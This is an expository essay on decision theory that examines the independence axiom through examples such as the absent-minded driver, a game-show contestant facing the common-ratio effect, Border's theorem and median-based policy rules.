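Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a middle course on when two options count as the same. They treat taking an apple from one tray as the same option as taking an apple from another unless the trays differ in a feature that matters under the guest's criteria. He may distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two, but he has no reason to care whether the tray also holds five pears or six. His choices can then violate consistency conditions again, so the conditions have some content. But we have to know his criteria before we can apply the conditions, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that Sen's basic point survives.

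### Wording, memory and earlier plans

Suppose one waiter tells the diner there is an even chance the kitchen still has both desserts, and another says there is an even chance it has run out of both. The diner orders ice cream from the first and cake from the second. He passes Houshalter's test if the exact words count as information, but fails if information consists of which possibilities are open and how likely they are. Unless the phrasing hints at something else, he should surely fail, because both waiters have told him the same thing.

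People's choices often depend on wording. AlexMennen suspected that framing effects like this one, along with circular preferences, explain more of the paradoxes of human choice than violations of independence do. If so, many people fail even the within-world standard.

It is harder to decide whether the agent's past should count. Houshalter described expected utility maximisation as "memoryless". An expected utility maximiser considers only what can still happen, so two with the same prospects and the same preferences will choose alike, whatever they went through before.

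Imagine two diners who have both just heard that the kitchen has both desserts. One has just sat down and would pay ten cents to have ice cream instead of cake. The other heard earlier that the desserts might have run out, paid ten cents to change his order from ice cream to cake, and planned to stick with cake. If only their prospects count as information, both must make the same choice, so the second diner pays another ten cents to switch back and completes the waiter's money pump. If his earlier plan counts too, he can keep the cake and avoid the second payment.

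In the thread, Houshalter argued that an agent that can commit itself in advance doesn't have to be memoryless. This argument seems to require that the agent's plans count as part of its information. An agent that violates independence and ignores its past can protect itself only by looking ahead, and Gustafsson designed his money pumps to exploit agents that look ahead.

But the same-information test gets weaker as we count more of the past as part of the agent's information. In Piccione and Rubinstein's terms, an agent has perfect recall if it remembers every information set it has been in and every action it has taken. Such an agent is never in the same information set twice, because it would have more to remember the second time, so it can't fail the test within a single life.

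The test can still compare an agent's choices in different possible worlds. Suppose a waiter tells the diner that the kitchen has both desserts. In one possible world the waiter is right, and in another he has misread the list. The diner can't tell these worlds apart, so the test requires him to place the same order in both. Houshalter's condition belongs to the within-world standard, but for an agent with a perfect memory it only compares choices in different possible worlds.

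### The driver who can't tell two exits apart

Someone with a poor memory can do worse by meeting the condition. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a man in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and when he comes to one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

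He would have to continue at the first exit and leave at the second to get home for certain. But he will have the same information at both exits, so no policy can specify this. He gets 0 if he always leaves and 1 if he always continues.

He can do better by randomising separately at each exit. Let p be his probability of continuing. He reaches the motel with probability p², gets home with probability p(1 − p), and ends up in the disastrous area with probability 1 − p. His expected payoff is

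p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The expected payoff there is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

| Probability of continuing | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Randomising at each exit helps the driver because he may then do different things at two exits he can't tell apart. Tossing a coin once in the bar, to choose between always leaving and always continuing, wouldn't help, because it would only average the payoffs of 0 and 1.

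Piccione and Rubinstein thought the example paradoxical because the driver may want to change his plan once he is on the road. Suppose he planned always to continue. When he comes to an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving has an expected payoff of 2, which is more than he would get at the motel. He now wants to leave, even though he knew all along that he would come to an exit and his preferences haven't changed.

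Randomising doesn't remove the problem. If the driver continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit he believes there is a 60% chance that it is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that, given this belief, he would now do best to continue with probability 1/3. But a driver who did this at both exits would have an expected payoff of 1 instead of 4/3. The new calculation still uses a 40% chance that he is at the second exit, although a driver who continued less often would reach it less often.

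In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry deny that there is any paradox. They find the driver's considerations in the bar and on the road different but not inconsistent. His original plan holds up if he decides only about the exit in front of him and assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other one. Leaving then has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein likewise find the plan stable when they model the driver as separate selves who choose independently.

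Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, regard this splitting of the driver as a drawback. They treat him as one person who is unsure both where he will end up and what time it is, and who learns something when he sees an exit. They conclude that he should continue with a probability of about 0.53, and that only this answer protects him from a series of bets that is sure to lose money. Judged from the bar, this policy has an expected payoff of about 1.28, slightly less than 4/3.

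### Not knowing where or when one is

The driver has a complete map of the road but doesn't know where he is on it. Wei Dai (2009), in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, argued that the independence axiom stops making sense for this kind of uncertainty. The axiom requires that an agent's preferences about one possible world not depend on what happens in another. This is normally plausible because only one of the worlds is real. But both exits are real, and what the driver does at the first determines whether he reaches the second.

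In Wei Dai's own example, which needs no such physical connection, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You don't know which vaccine works, and you want at least one of you to get it. Since you and your copy have the same information and will press the same button, you should press C.

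The usual expected utility calculation doesn't work here. You can't assign a utility to getting vaccine A yourself, because its value depends on which vaccine your copy gets. You can assign a utility to the combined outcome for both of you, but then the probability that you are the original plays no part in the decision. Vladimir Nesov replied that an agent in this position should compare complete strategies, treating its uncertainty about where it is as a requirement to act the same way in situations it can't tell apart.

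The diner can't use this argument as an excuse. He knows where he is and what time it is, and is unsure only whether the kitchen has any dessert left. If it does, no second, empty kitchen exists that could affect how much he enjoys his cake.

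## Paying across possible worlds for what was free

The diner meets both of Houshalter's conditions for consistency. AlexMennen objects to the diner's two orders taken together, judged before the diner knows which scenario he will be in.

AlexMennen's example has three outcomes, A, B and C, and two scenarios, X and Y. In X, the agent picks A or B and gets what it picked. In Y, it also picks A or B, but it has only an even chance of getting its pick and otherwise gets C. It makes no other decision in either scenario. The agent pays to pick A in X and B in Y, although it could have picked B in X and A in Y for free.

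For the diner, A is ice cream, B is cake and C is no dessert. Suppose the restaurant charges him ten cents extra for ice cream when the waiter is sure of the kitchen, and ten cents extra for cake when the waiter is in doubt. He still orders ice cream in the first case and cake in the second. AlexMennen makes Y twice as likely as X, so the waiter is sure with probability 1/3 and in doubt with probability 2/3.

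The diner has a 1/3 chance of ice cream, which he gets whenever the waiter is sure. When the waiter is in doubt, the diner gets cake half the time, so overall he has a 1/3 chance of cake and a 1/3 chance of nothing. If he reversed both orders, he would get cake when the waiter is sure and ice cream half the time when the waiter is in doubt, again with a 1/3 chance each of cake, ice cream and nothing. Both policies give him the same chance of each dessert, but his own always costs him ten cents and the reverse is free.

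The policies match because, once the probability of each scenario is counted, his order is as likely to make a difference in X as in Y. His order always makes a difference when the waiter is sure (X), but only half the time when the waiter is in doubt (Y), so Y has to be twice as likely as X. More generally, if his order makes a difference in Y with probability q, the policies match when X has probability q/(1 + q).

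The diner's order for cake looks odd even without the fees or this particular prior, because he prefers ice cream when he is sure to get it. The example would be stronger if each choice looked sensible by itself and the trouble appeared only when we combined them.

### Three thousand dollars for certain

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a pair of choices like this in 1979. They asked people to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and also between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Lim and Strzalecki (2026) report in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* that only 20% of people chose the chance of $4,000 in the first choice, but 65% did in the second.

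The second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four, so economists call this pattern of choices the common-ratio effect. No assignment of utilities explains both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $4,000 has a utility of 1, taking the certain $3,000 requires $3,000 to have a utility above 0.8. Preferring a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000 requires that utility to be below 0.8. Yet neither choice is foolish, because in each pair one option has the larger prize and the other has the better chance of winning.

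Some of the shift may be due to carelessness. For anyone who maximises expected utility, the gap between the two options is only a quarter as large in the second pair, so random errors will reverse more choices there. Lim and Strzalecki treat this as a serious problem for experiments of this kind. But if everyone in a group had the same tastes, errors equally likely to favour either option would only push the split towards fifty-fifty, and here the majority changed sides.

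Now imagine a contestant on a game show who has these common preferences. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the host will offer her the choice with the certain $3,000 and an 80% chance that he will offer her the long-shot choice. These are her prospects under each of her four policies:

| Policy | $4,000 | $3,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own: the certain $3,000, but the long shot at $4,000 | 16% | 20% | 64% |
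| The opposite: the 80% chance of $4,000, but the long shot at $3,000 | 16% | 20% | 64% |
| $3,000 in both scenarios | 0 | 40% | 60% |
| $4,000 in both scenarios | 32% | 0 | 68% |

Her policy gives her $3,000 whenever she gets the choice with the certain prize, which is 20% of the time. The other choice gives her a 16% chance of $4,000 (20% of 80%). The opposite policy gives her the same chances, but the $4,000 now comes from the choice with the certain prize (80% of 20%) and the $3,000 from the other choice (25% of 80%).

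If the host charges $10 for the option she prefers in each scenario, and she pays, she has a 20% chance of $2,990, a 16% chance of $3,990 and a 64% chance of losing $10. She could have had the same chances of winning without paying. The example assumes that she prefers those options strongly enough to pay $10, but a smaller fee, such as ten cents, would also work.

Her policy has the same prospects as tossing a fair coin to decide whether to go for $3,000 in both scenarios or $4,000 in both. Someone who violates the independence axiom may prefer this mixture to either policy it combines. That preference would explain why she wants the mixture, but not why she pays for it.

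The same thing happens with Allais's choices if a person thinks the two choices are equally likely to come up. Border (2016), in *Notes on selected topics in decision-making under uncertainty*, works this out for prizes of $1 million and $5 million. In the version with a hundred tickets, the common answers give that person a 50% chance of $2,400, a 16.5% chance of $2,500 and a 33.5% chance of nothing. The opposite answers give the same chances.

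### Border's theorem

These examples follow a general pattern that the economist Kim Border had identified long before. Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, proved that a choice function either fits expected utility or is "ex ante dominated for some prior".

A choice function picks one lottery from each of several sets of lotteries. If each set contains the options in one scenario, the choice function is a policy. The policy fits expected utility if we can give every prize a utility, higher for larger prizes, so that the lottery it picks in each scenario has a higher expected utility than any other option there.

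One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every amount, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that amount or more, and for some amount it gives a better chance. If we weight the scenarios by a prior, each policy produces an overall lottery. A policy is ex ante dominated for that prior if some other policy's overall lottery stochastically dominates its own.

Payró (2019), in *Revealed Preference and the Subjective State Space Hypothesis*, gives the theorem's conditions. The prizes are amounts of money from a closed and bounded set, and utility increases with the amount. A prize also has to be worth the same in every scenario. If the contestant needed $3,000 for her rent in one scenario but not in the other, it would be a mistake to add up her chances of $3,000 across both.

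Border's 2016 notes prove a version for finitely many prizes, scenarios and options. If no utilities fit a policy, then for some prior there is an alternative policy that never picks what the original picks, and whose overall lottery either dominates the original's or is identical to it. The alternative may choose at random among the other options in a scenario. Without the fees, the contestant's policy and its alternative give identical lotteries. Border adds that an arbitrarily small change to the options, such as the host's fee, is enough to turn a tie into dominance.

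Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Suppose that some utilities do fit. Then in every scenario the agent's pick has a higher expected utility than each alternative, so on any prior its policy has a higher expected utility than a policy that always picks something else. But a lottery that dominates another never has a lower expected utility. To see this for the contestant's prizes, let a be the extra utility of $3,000 over nothing, and b the extra utility of $4,000 over $3,000. Then

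EU = u(nothing) + a × P($3,000 or more) + b × P($4,000 or more)

Since a and b are positive, raising either probability raises the expected utility. So no policy that always picks something else can dominate or match the agent's own.

For the other half, we have to find the prior when no utilities fit. Taking the certain $3,000 over the 80% chance of $4,000 raises the contestant's chance of winning at least $3,000 by 0.2 and lowers her chance of winning $4,000 by 0.8. Her long-shot choice lowers the chance of at least $3,000 by 0.05 and raises the chance of $4,000 by 0.2. Her utilities therefore have to satisfy

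0.2a − 0.8b > 0 and −0.05a + 0.2b > 0

We can draw each condition as an arrow from the origin, one to (0.2, −0.8) and the other to (−0.05, 0.2). The requirements that a and b be positive give two more arrows, to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suitable values of a and b exist exactly when some straight line through the origin has all four arrows strictly on one side. There is no such line here, because the arrows for the contestant's two choices point in opposite directions.

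With more prizes, the arrows have more coordinates, the line becomes a plane or hyperplane, and there is one arrow for every option the agent rejects. The separating hyperplane theorem then says that we can get all the arrows on one side unless some weighted average of them is zero. Border uses this fact in a form called Gordan's alternative, a close relative of Farkas' lemma. For the contestant, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8:

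0.2 × (0.2, −0.8) + 0.8 × (−0.05, 0.2) = (0, 0)

In the example, these are the probabilities of her two scenarios, and the rest of the proof explains why. Suppose a weighted average of the arrows is zero. Some of the weight must be on the agent's choices, because the arrows that represent preferring more money have no negative coordinates and can't cancel one another. If we set these money arrows aside and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1, the total weight on a scenario's arrows is the probability of that scenario. The share of that weight on each option the agent rejected there is the probability that the alternative policy picks it.

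Without the arrows that make more money better, the average can't have a positive coordinate, since adding them back has to bring it to zero. Each coordinate is the agent's chance of winning some amount or more, minus the alternative policy's chance. If cᵢ is the agent's pick in scenario i, dᵢ the alternative's, and πᵢ the probability of the scenario, then

Σ πᵢ(dᵢ − cᵢ) ≥ 0

at every level of winnings, where each lottery stands for its chances of reaching that level. If the sum is positive anywhere, the alternative dominates. If it is zero everywhere, the two overall lotteries are the same.

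### Where the theorem applies

An older theorem covers outcomes that aren't amounts of money, such as the diner's desserts. In 1975 Peter Fishburn proved that choices between pairs of lotteries over any finite set of outcomes fit expected utility if and only if no weighted mixture of the chosen lotteries equals the mixture of the rejected ones with the same weights. The proof is the same as before, minus the arrows that make larger prizes better. So if no utilities fit a set of choices between pairs, there is a prior on which those choices produce the same overall lottery as the opposite choices. For the diner, that prior is 1/3 and 2/3.

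Both theorems also apply to agents who never directly break the independence axiom. Suppose the host replaces the 80% chance of $4,000 with a gamble that pays $4,000 with probability 20%, $3,000 with probability 75% and otherwise nothing. The contestant still takes the certain $3,000, and she still goes for $4,000 in the long-shot choice. Lim and Strzalecki, who designed this pair of choices to remove the effect of random errors, point out that the axiom as usually worded doesn't apply to this case, because we can't turn one choice into the other by mixing its options with a third lottery. But no utilities fit her answers. If a fair coin decides which choice she gets, she has a 10% chance of $4,000, a 50% chance of $3,000 and a 40% chance of nothing, and she would have the same chances if she gave the opposite answer to both choices.

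An agent whose scenarios have little in common can do almost anything and still fit expected utility. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes for each gamble at random from a continuous range, any set of answers will fit some utility function with probability 1. Because every question has new prizes, there are always enough adjustable utilities to explain each answer. They confirmed this with choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, whose designers drew the gambles in roughly this way. None of the 4,741 participants who answered at least two questions violated expected utility.

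Some participants violated the cross-world standard once Lim and Strzalecki added the requirement that more money is better. Of the 2,035 participants whose questions made a violation possible, 414 committed one. By Border's theorem, for each of these 414 people there is a prior over the questions on which different answers would have given them a better overall lottery, even with no fee involved. The standard therefore rules out few patterns of choice when the prizes are unrelated, but many more when the same few prizes recur at different odds.

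### Any prior will do if the agent can randomise

Border's theorem provides only one prior, and the agent might have a different one. Suppose the contestant thinks her two scenarios are equally likely. Her policy then gives her a 50% chance of $3,000, a 10% chance of $4,000 and a 40% chance of nothing, and she always pays the $10. None of the other three policies in the table dominates it. Going for $3,000 in both scenarios gives up any chance of $4,000, and the other two policies raise her chance of getting nothing.

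But she can do better by randomising. In the long-shot scenario, she should always take the 25% chance of $3,000. In the scenario with the certain $3,000, she should take the gamble with probability 1/4 and the certain money with probability 3/4. Her chance of $3,000 is then

½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½

and her chance of $4,000 is ½ × ¼ × 0.8, or 10%. She has the same chances as before but pays the fee only 37.5% of the time.

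This works for every prior that gives each scenario some chance. Let π be the prior from Border's theorem and μ the agent's own. In scenario i, the agent switches from its usual pick to the alternative's with probability επᵢ/μᵢ, where ε is a positive number small enough that none of these probabilities exceeds 1. The agent reaches the scenario with probability μᵢ, so the overall change in its prospects is

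Σ μᵢ × (επᵢ/μᵢ) × (dᵢ − cᵢ) = ε Σ πᵢ(dᵢ − cᵢ)

The agent's own prior cancels out, leaving the improvement from Border's theorem multiplied by ε. Therefore, if the alternative policy dominated on the prior π, the randomised one dominates on μ. In the contestant's case ε is 0.625, so she avoids the fee 62.5% of the time.

She could randomise without a coin by looking at her watch and taking the gamble only if the second hand is in the first quarter of the dial. An agent that can condition its choice on an irrelevant detail like this can follow a randomised policy in practice.

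The improvement can be tiny. If the contestant thinks there is only a one in a thousand chance that the host will offer her the certain $3,000, then ε can be at most 0.005. At that value, she would avoid the $10 fee about once in two hundred shows, saving five cents per show on average. If she gives that scenario no chance, the argument doesn't apply. As long as she thinks both scenarios are possible, she wastes something, and her exact prior affects only how much.

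### A loss that no single world contains

Houshalter objected that nothing goes wrong in any world, and this is true of the contestant. If the host offers her the certain $3,000, she goes home with $2,990. The opposite policy would have given her a 20% chance of going home with nothing, and she was glad to pay $10 to avoid that. If he offers her the long shots, she gets the one she prefers. She never has reason to wish she had taken the other option available to her.

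This makes her different from the victim of a Dutch book. Border (2020) proves in *The uses of alternatives in economic theory* that a bookmaker's odds either correspond to probabilities or let someone win money from the bookmaker whatever happens. The contestant's policy costs her $10 whatever happens, but the opposite policy wouldn't leave her better off in every case.

It gives her a better lottery. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $110 if it lands tails. The first ticket turns out better if the coin lands heads, but that doesn't make the tickets equally good before the toss, or make the first one worth paying extra for.

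Gustafsson (2020) relies on a principle of this kind in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. If we can pair each outcome of one lottery with a better and equally likely outcome of another, a rational agent prefers the second lottery. Without the fee, the contestant would have the same 20% chance of winning $3,000 instead of $2,990, and her other two outcomes would also be better and equally likely. Gustafsson argues that people who dislike risk should accept this principle too, since the better lottery is no riskier. The philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's choices as rational, accepts an even stronger principle.

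So the contestant should agree that, ex ante, the opposite policy's lottery is better than her own. Houshalter is right that she has lost nothing in the world she is in, if a loss means ending up with something she likes less than what she could have chosen there. But the absence of such a loss in each world doesn't answer AlexMennen's charge that she pays for chances she could have had for free.

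### Fees that nobody collects

Real game shows don't charge contestants for the option they prefer. Without the fee, the contestant's policy and its opposite are equally good given the prior of 20% and 80%, and she wastes nothing.

The same problem can arise without a fee. Suppose the long shot at the smaller prize pays $3,100 instead of $3,000, and she still prefers the 20% chance of $4,000. If she also takes the certain $3,000 in the other scenario, she has a 16% chance of $4,000 and a 20% chance of $3,000. The opposite policy would give her a 16% chance of $4,000 and a 20% chance of $3,100. Her policy is worse even though nobody has charged her anything or tried to exploit her. Any agent whose preferences are strong enough to persist despite a small fee can also end up with a worse policy when the prizes differ slightly.

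A contestant who happens to face only the original choices can reply that these are different prizes and that she has never turned down the better lottery. Gustafsson would reject this defence, because he relies on the same premise about possible situations as in his money-pump arguments. On that premise, the objection stands because a slightly different show would have led her to a dominated policy.

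Somebody who doubts that premise can accept the whole calculation and still deny that a preference is made worse by the trouble it would cause on a show that nobody has produced. The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that violating independence must actually leave an agent worse off. It doesn't show that the loss depends on an exploiter, since ordinary differences between prizes can produce it.

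### Scenarios that nobody weighed together

The calculation also assumes that the agent has a prior over the scenarios. A contestant the host calls up from the audience may never have thought about the choice she didn't get. She has compared $3,000 with a gamble, but she hasn't compared policies. The result about randomising helps if she has a prior that we don't know, but not if she has none.

Gustafsson deals with this by including the prior in his decision tree. A fair coin determines which of Allais's two choices a person will face, and each preferred option comes with a small cost. If the person follows their preferences whichever way the coin lands, their overall lottery is worse than if they had chosen the opposite in both cases. Both situations are now branches of a single gamble, and the person knows the odds before the toss. Gustafsson generalised the tree from an argument that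 Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Twenty years after Raiffa, the economist Peter Hammond defended independence with a different tree.

This tree starts with a coin toss rather than a choice, but Gustafsson argues that an agent can still choose between plans there, because plans cover future choices as well as present ones. He adds that we could instead start with a choice between entering the tree and accepting the worse lottery. Someone with Allais's preferences would end up with the worse lottery either way, if they follow those preferences after the toss.

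An experimenter could easily set up a similar case. Suppose she asks someone both of Kahneman and Tversky's questions and then pays out on one chosen at random, with a 20% chance of choosing the question about the certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of choosing the other. If the participant gives the common answers and pays for them, the arithmetic in the table applies to their actual winnings. They can't object that they had no reason to consider the questions together.

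This doesn't apply to the contestant whom the host called up without warning. She could only be at fault for what she would do in a situation like the experimenter's, so the case against her again needs Gustafsson's premise about possible situations. An agent that does weigh its scenarios in advance can instead take the approach Armstrong and Houshalter favoured, choosing its whole policy at once and rejecting any policy that another dominates. For the contestant, that could mean choosing the opposite policy, which gives her the same chances of winning without the fee. But that policy requires her to turn down the certain $3,000 if the host offers it, and to try for the smaller prize if he offers the long shots, even though in each case she would rather pay $10 to do otherwise.

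## Choosing one policy for every situation

To choose a whole policy at once, the contestant would list all her policies before the show, work out the overall lottery each one produces, rank those lotteries by some rule, and follow the highest-ranked policy. Armstrong called this a single "ultra-choice". An agent that chooses this way is a whole-policy chooser.

To keep her from wasting money, her rule only has to rank one lottery above another whenever the first stochastically dominates the second. Her original policy gives her the same chances of winning as the opposite policy but always costs her $10, so any such rule ranks the opposite policy higher. For the same reason, no dominated policy can come first on any list.

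A rule can have this property and still violate independence. Quah (2025) notes that Allais's criticism led economists to develop theories that relax independence but keep completeness, transitivity and the preference for dominating lotteries. Most people may find it hard to meet even these conditions. Quah tested all the axioms together in an experiment and found that the vast majority of participants departed from independence only slightly compared with their departures from the other conditions. This suggests that independence isn't the main condition ordinary choosers fail to meet, though it doesn't count against whole-policy choice as an ideal.

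### What the contestant gives up

Suppose the contestant treats a chance p of winning a prize as worth p/(2 − p) of the prize. A certain prize is then worth its full value, an 80% chance two-thirds of it, a 25% chance one-seventh and a 20% chance one-ninth. She values the 80% chance of $4,000 at $2,667, so she prefers the certain $3,000. She values the 20% chance of $4,000 at $444 and the 25% chance of $3,000 at $429, so she prefers the chance of $4,000. These are the common preferences that no assignment of utilities explains.

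For a lottery with several outcomes, she starts from the worst and adds the value of each step up, weighted by her chance of getting at least that far. If the outcomes are x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, from worst to best, the score is

x₀ + Σ w(chance of xᵢ or more) × (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁), where w(p) = p/(2 − p)

This is a simple case of rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. *On The Independence Axiom* lists rank-dependent utility among the best-known alternatives to expected utility. The score rises whenever a chance of doing better rises, so the rule always ranks a dominating lottery above the one it dominates.

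With a 20% chance of the scenario with the certain prize, and the $10 fees in place, her policies score as follows:

| Policy | Where she pays the fee | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 in both scenarios | Long-shot scenario | $753 |
| $3,000 in both scenarios | Certain-prize scenario | $749 |
| The opposite policy | Nowhere | $745 |
| Her original policy | Both scenarios | $735 |

She will go for $4,000 in both scenarios. She still pays $10 if she gets the long shots, but the $10 isn't wasted, because no other policy gives her a 32% chance of about $4,000.

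However, she now has to turn down the certain $3,000 if the host offers it. If that were the only choice she could ever face, she would take the money even with the fee. She rejects it as part of a policy because, before the show, her overall chance of winning nothing is at least 60% whatever she does. She has no sure gain to protect at that point and can only make her chance of winning somewhat better or worse. Once the host offers her the $3,000, she may be tempted to take it.

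She also can't decide what to do in one scenario without considering the others. An expected utility maximiser can, because a policy's expected utility is the sum of its expected utilities in the separate scenarios, weighted by their probabilities. The best policy therefore consists of the best choice in each scenario. For thirty separate yes-or-no choices, that takes thirty comparisons. A whole-policy chooser with an arbitrary rule might have to compare 2³⁰ policies, more than a billion, and nobody could literally compare every policy for a whole life.

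### A rule that looks only at the middle

Armstrong wanted an agent that chooses one policy for every situation to rank policies by their median outcome. A policy has at least a 50% chance of doing as well as its median outcome or better, and at least a 50% chance of doing as well or worse. To use this rule, the agent only has to rank outcomes from worst to best, without measuring how much better one is than another.

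One attraction of the median is how a median chooser handles a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks you for $5 and promises an enormous reward in return. You don't believe him, but even a tiny chance of so large a reward gives the payment a huge expected value. An agent whose utilities have no upper limit may have to pay. A median chooser keeps the $5, because the promise will almost certainly come to nothing. The median also exists for some distributions that have no average, such as the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails.

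But a rule that ignores a tiny chance of a vast reward also ignores much larger chances of disaster. AlexMennen imagined an agent whose only decision is whether to press a button that has a 49% chance of killing it and otherwise gives it $5. The median outcome is $5 if the agent presses and nothing if it doesn't, so it presses.

The same thing happens with seat belts. Suppose an agent's total chance of dying because it isn't wearing a seat belt, over all its journeys, is less than one half. If it considers this risk alone, it never buckles up, because buckling is a slight nuisance and the median outcome is survival either way. House insurance is also worthless to it. Losing the house puts it in the worse half of its possible outcomes even if the insurer pays, so the payment doesn't affect the median.

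None of these mistakes involves a dominated policy. Pressing the button gives a 51% chance of gaining $5, and going without insurance saves the premium if the house doesn't burn down. Avoiding dominated policies is therefore a very weak requirement, and a rule can meet it and still lead to terrible choices.

The median rule doesn't fully meet even this requirement. Suppose the host takes his $10 only from contestants who win something. Under all four policies, the contestant has a more than 50% chance of winning nothing, so each policy has a median of zero. The rule therefore ranks them equally and allows her to pay the fee in both scenarios, although the opposite policy dominates. AlexMennen gave another example, in which one policy carries a 49% chance of death and another a 49% chance of a light injury. If the policies are otherwise the same, the median chooser is indifferent between them.

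This fault is easy to fix. A dominated lottery never has a higher median than the lottery that dominates it, so the agent could break ties by discarding dominated policies. It would then choose the light injury, but it would still press the button.

Armstrong accepted that the median does badly on isolated problems, but replied that real agents face many risks together, including crossing streets, smoking and walking close to the edges of tall buildings. A median chooser has to take some precautions if the combined chance of death would exceed one half without them. It would still accept a 49.99% chance of death if death were the only harm it could suffer. If light injuries are also possible, it has to keep the total chance of any injury below one half. Light injuries are much more common than deaths, so Armstrong expected this to make deaths rare.

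AlexMennen objected that this works only if the same precautions prevent both. An agent that is sure to be in the worse half of its outcomes has no reason to prevent further harm, and after a bad enough injury it could even kill itself without lowering the median.

AlexMennen then found a better argument for Armstrong's side. Suppose the agent's life could turn out in many different ways even if it survives. If it presses the button, it has a 49% chance of dying, so its median outcome is worse than about 98% of the lives it might otherwise lead. Five dollars can't make up for that, so the agent doesn't press the button. So risks below 50% do affect the median when the rest of the agent's future is uncertain enough. The severity of those risks still doesn't matter, because making an outcome ten times worse doesn't change the median if that outcome was already certain to be in the worse half.

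AlexMennen also thought the median chooser refuses the mugger for the wrong reason. It treats paying the mugger and wearing a seat belt as the same choice, a small sacrifice for an unlikely benefit. An expected utility maximiser whose utilities have an upper limit can wear a seat belt and still refuse the mugger, because no reward is good enough to make up for such a tiny probability. Since such an agent obeys the independence axiom, the mugging isn't a strong reason to give the axiom up.

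### Averaging more of the range

The next day Armstrong (2015), in *Mean of quantiles*, offered a compromise. Instead of using only the median, an agent could average the median with the lower and upper quartiles, which are the points a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the distribution. More generally, it could divide the distribution into n equally likely parts and average the n − 1 points that separate them:

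[G(1/n) + G(2/n) + … + G((n − 1)/n)] / (n − 1)

Here G(q) is the outcome a fraction q of the way up, so n = 2 gives the median and n = 4 gives the average of the three quartile points. The agent now needs numerical values for its outcomes, since it can't average outcomes that are only ranked.

An agent using the quartile version won't press the button. The lower-quartile outcome of pressing is death, and if death is bad enough, the $5 at the other two points doesn't make up for it. But the agent would press a button with a 24% chance of death, because the worst of the three points is then $5. The agent would also value an 80% chance of $4,000 the same as $4,000 for certain.

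With n = 100, the agent ignores disasters with a probability below 1%. In a comment on the post, gjm showed that as n grows, the formula approaches ordinary expected utility, provided that the expectation exists. Armstrong noted that for large enough n, the agent pays Pascal's mugger. For any fixed n, the rule ignores some sufficiently unlikely outcomes, so the agent can still be indifferent between a policy and another that dominates it.

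Another commenter, Lumifer, asked what would make one compromise better than another. Houshalter, whose suggestion had inspired Armstrong's, answered that the choice is partly subjective and depends on what people want. Houshalter's version was to average several random draws from the distribution, repeat this many times, and take the median of the averages. The statistician John Tukey's trimean, which gjm mentioned, is like Armstrong's quartile average but counts the median twice. The idea of choosing a whole policy doesn't favour any of these rules over the others, or over expected utility.

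### A couple who want to be fair

Some reasons for violating independence don't involve ignoring rare outcomes. The researcher Scott Garrabrant imagines a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a wonderful job in California, in which case they will certainly move there. Alice would like California about as much as Boston. Since Bob is likely to get so much of what he wants, they agree to move to Atlanta if the job falls through.

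The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta. But if they have an 80% chance of California, they prefer Atlanta to Boston as the other outcome. This violates the independence axiom.

A numerical version shows how a single rule can produce both preferences. Suppose the cities are worth these amounts to each of them:

| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 |
| Boston | 3 | 3 |
| California | 3 | 10 |

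Suppose also that they multiply Alice's expected value by Bob's, which favours plans that leave neither of them badly off. Boston scores 3 × 3 = 9 and Atlanta 4 × 1 = 4, so without the job they choose Boston. With an 80% chance of the job, planning on Atlanta if the job doesn't come through gives Alice 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2 and Bob 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, which multiply to 26.2. Planning on Boston instead gives them 3 and 8.6, which multiply to 25.8, so they plan on Atlanta.

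Their rule never picks a plan if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other, so they don't waste anything either. A defender of the axiom could reply that fairness between two people tells us little about one person's preferences. Garrabrant thinks a single person may reasonably treat their own competing desires the same way. This is more persuasive for someone torn between a career and a family than for the diner, who only wants dessert.

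### Many decisions at once

A whole-policy chooser's rule may matter less as its decisions accumulate. Armstrong pointed out that the median of a distribution is never further from its average than one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely the outcomes spread. In fact,

|mean − median| ≤ average distance from the mean ≤ standard deviation

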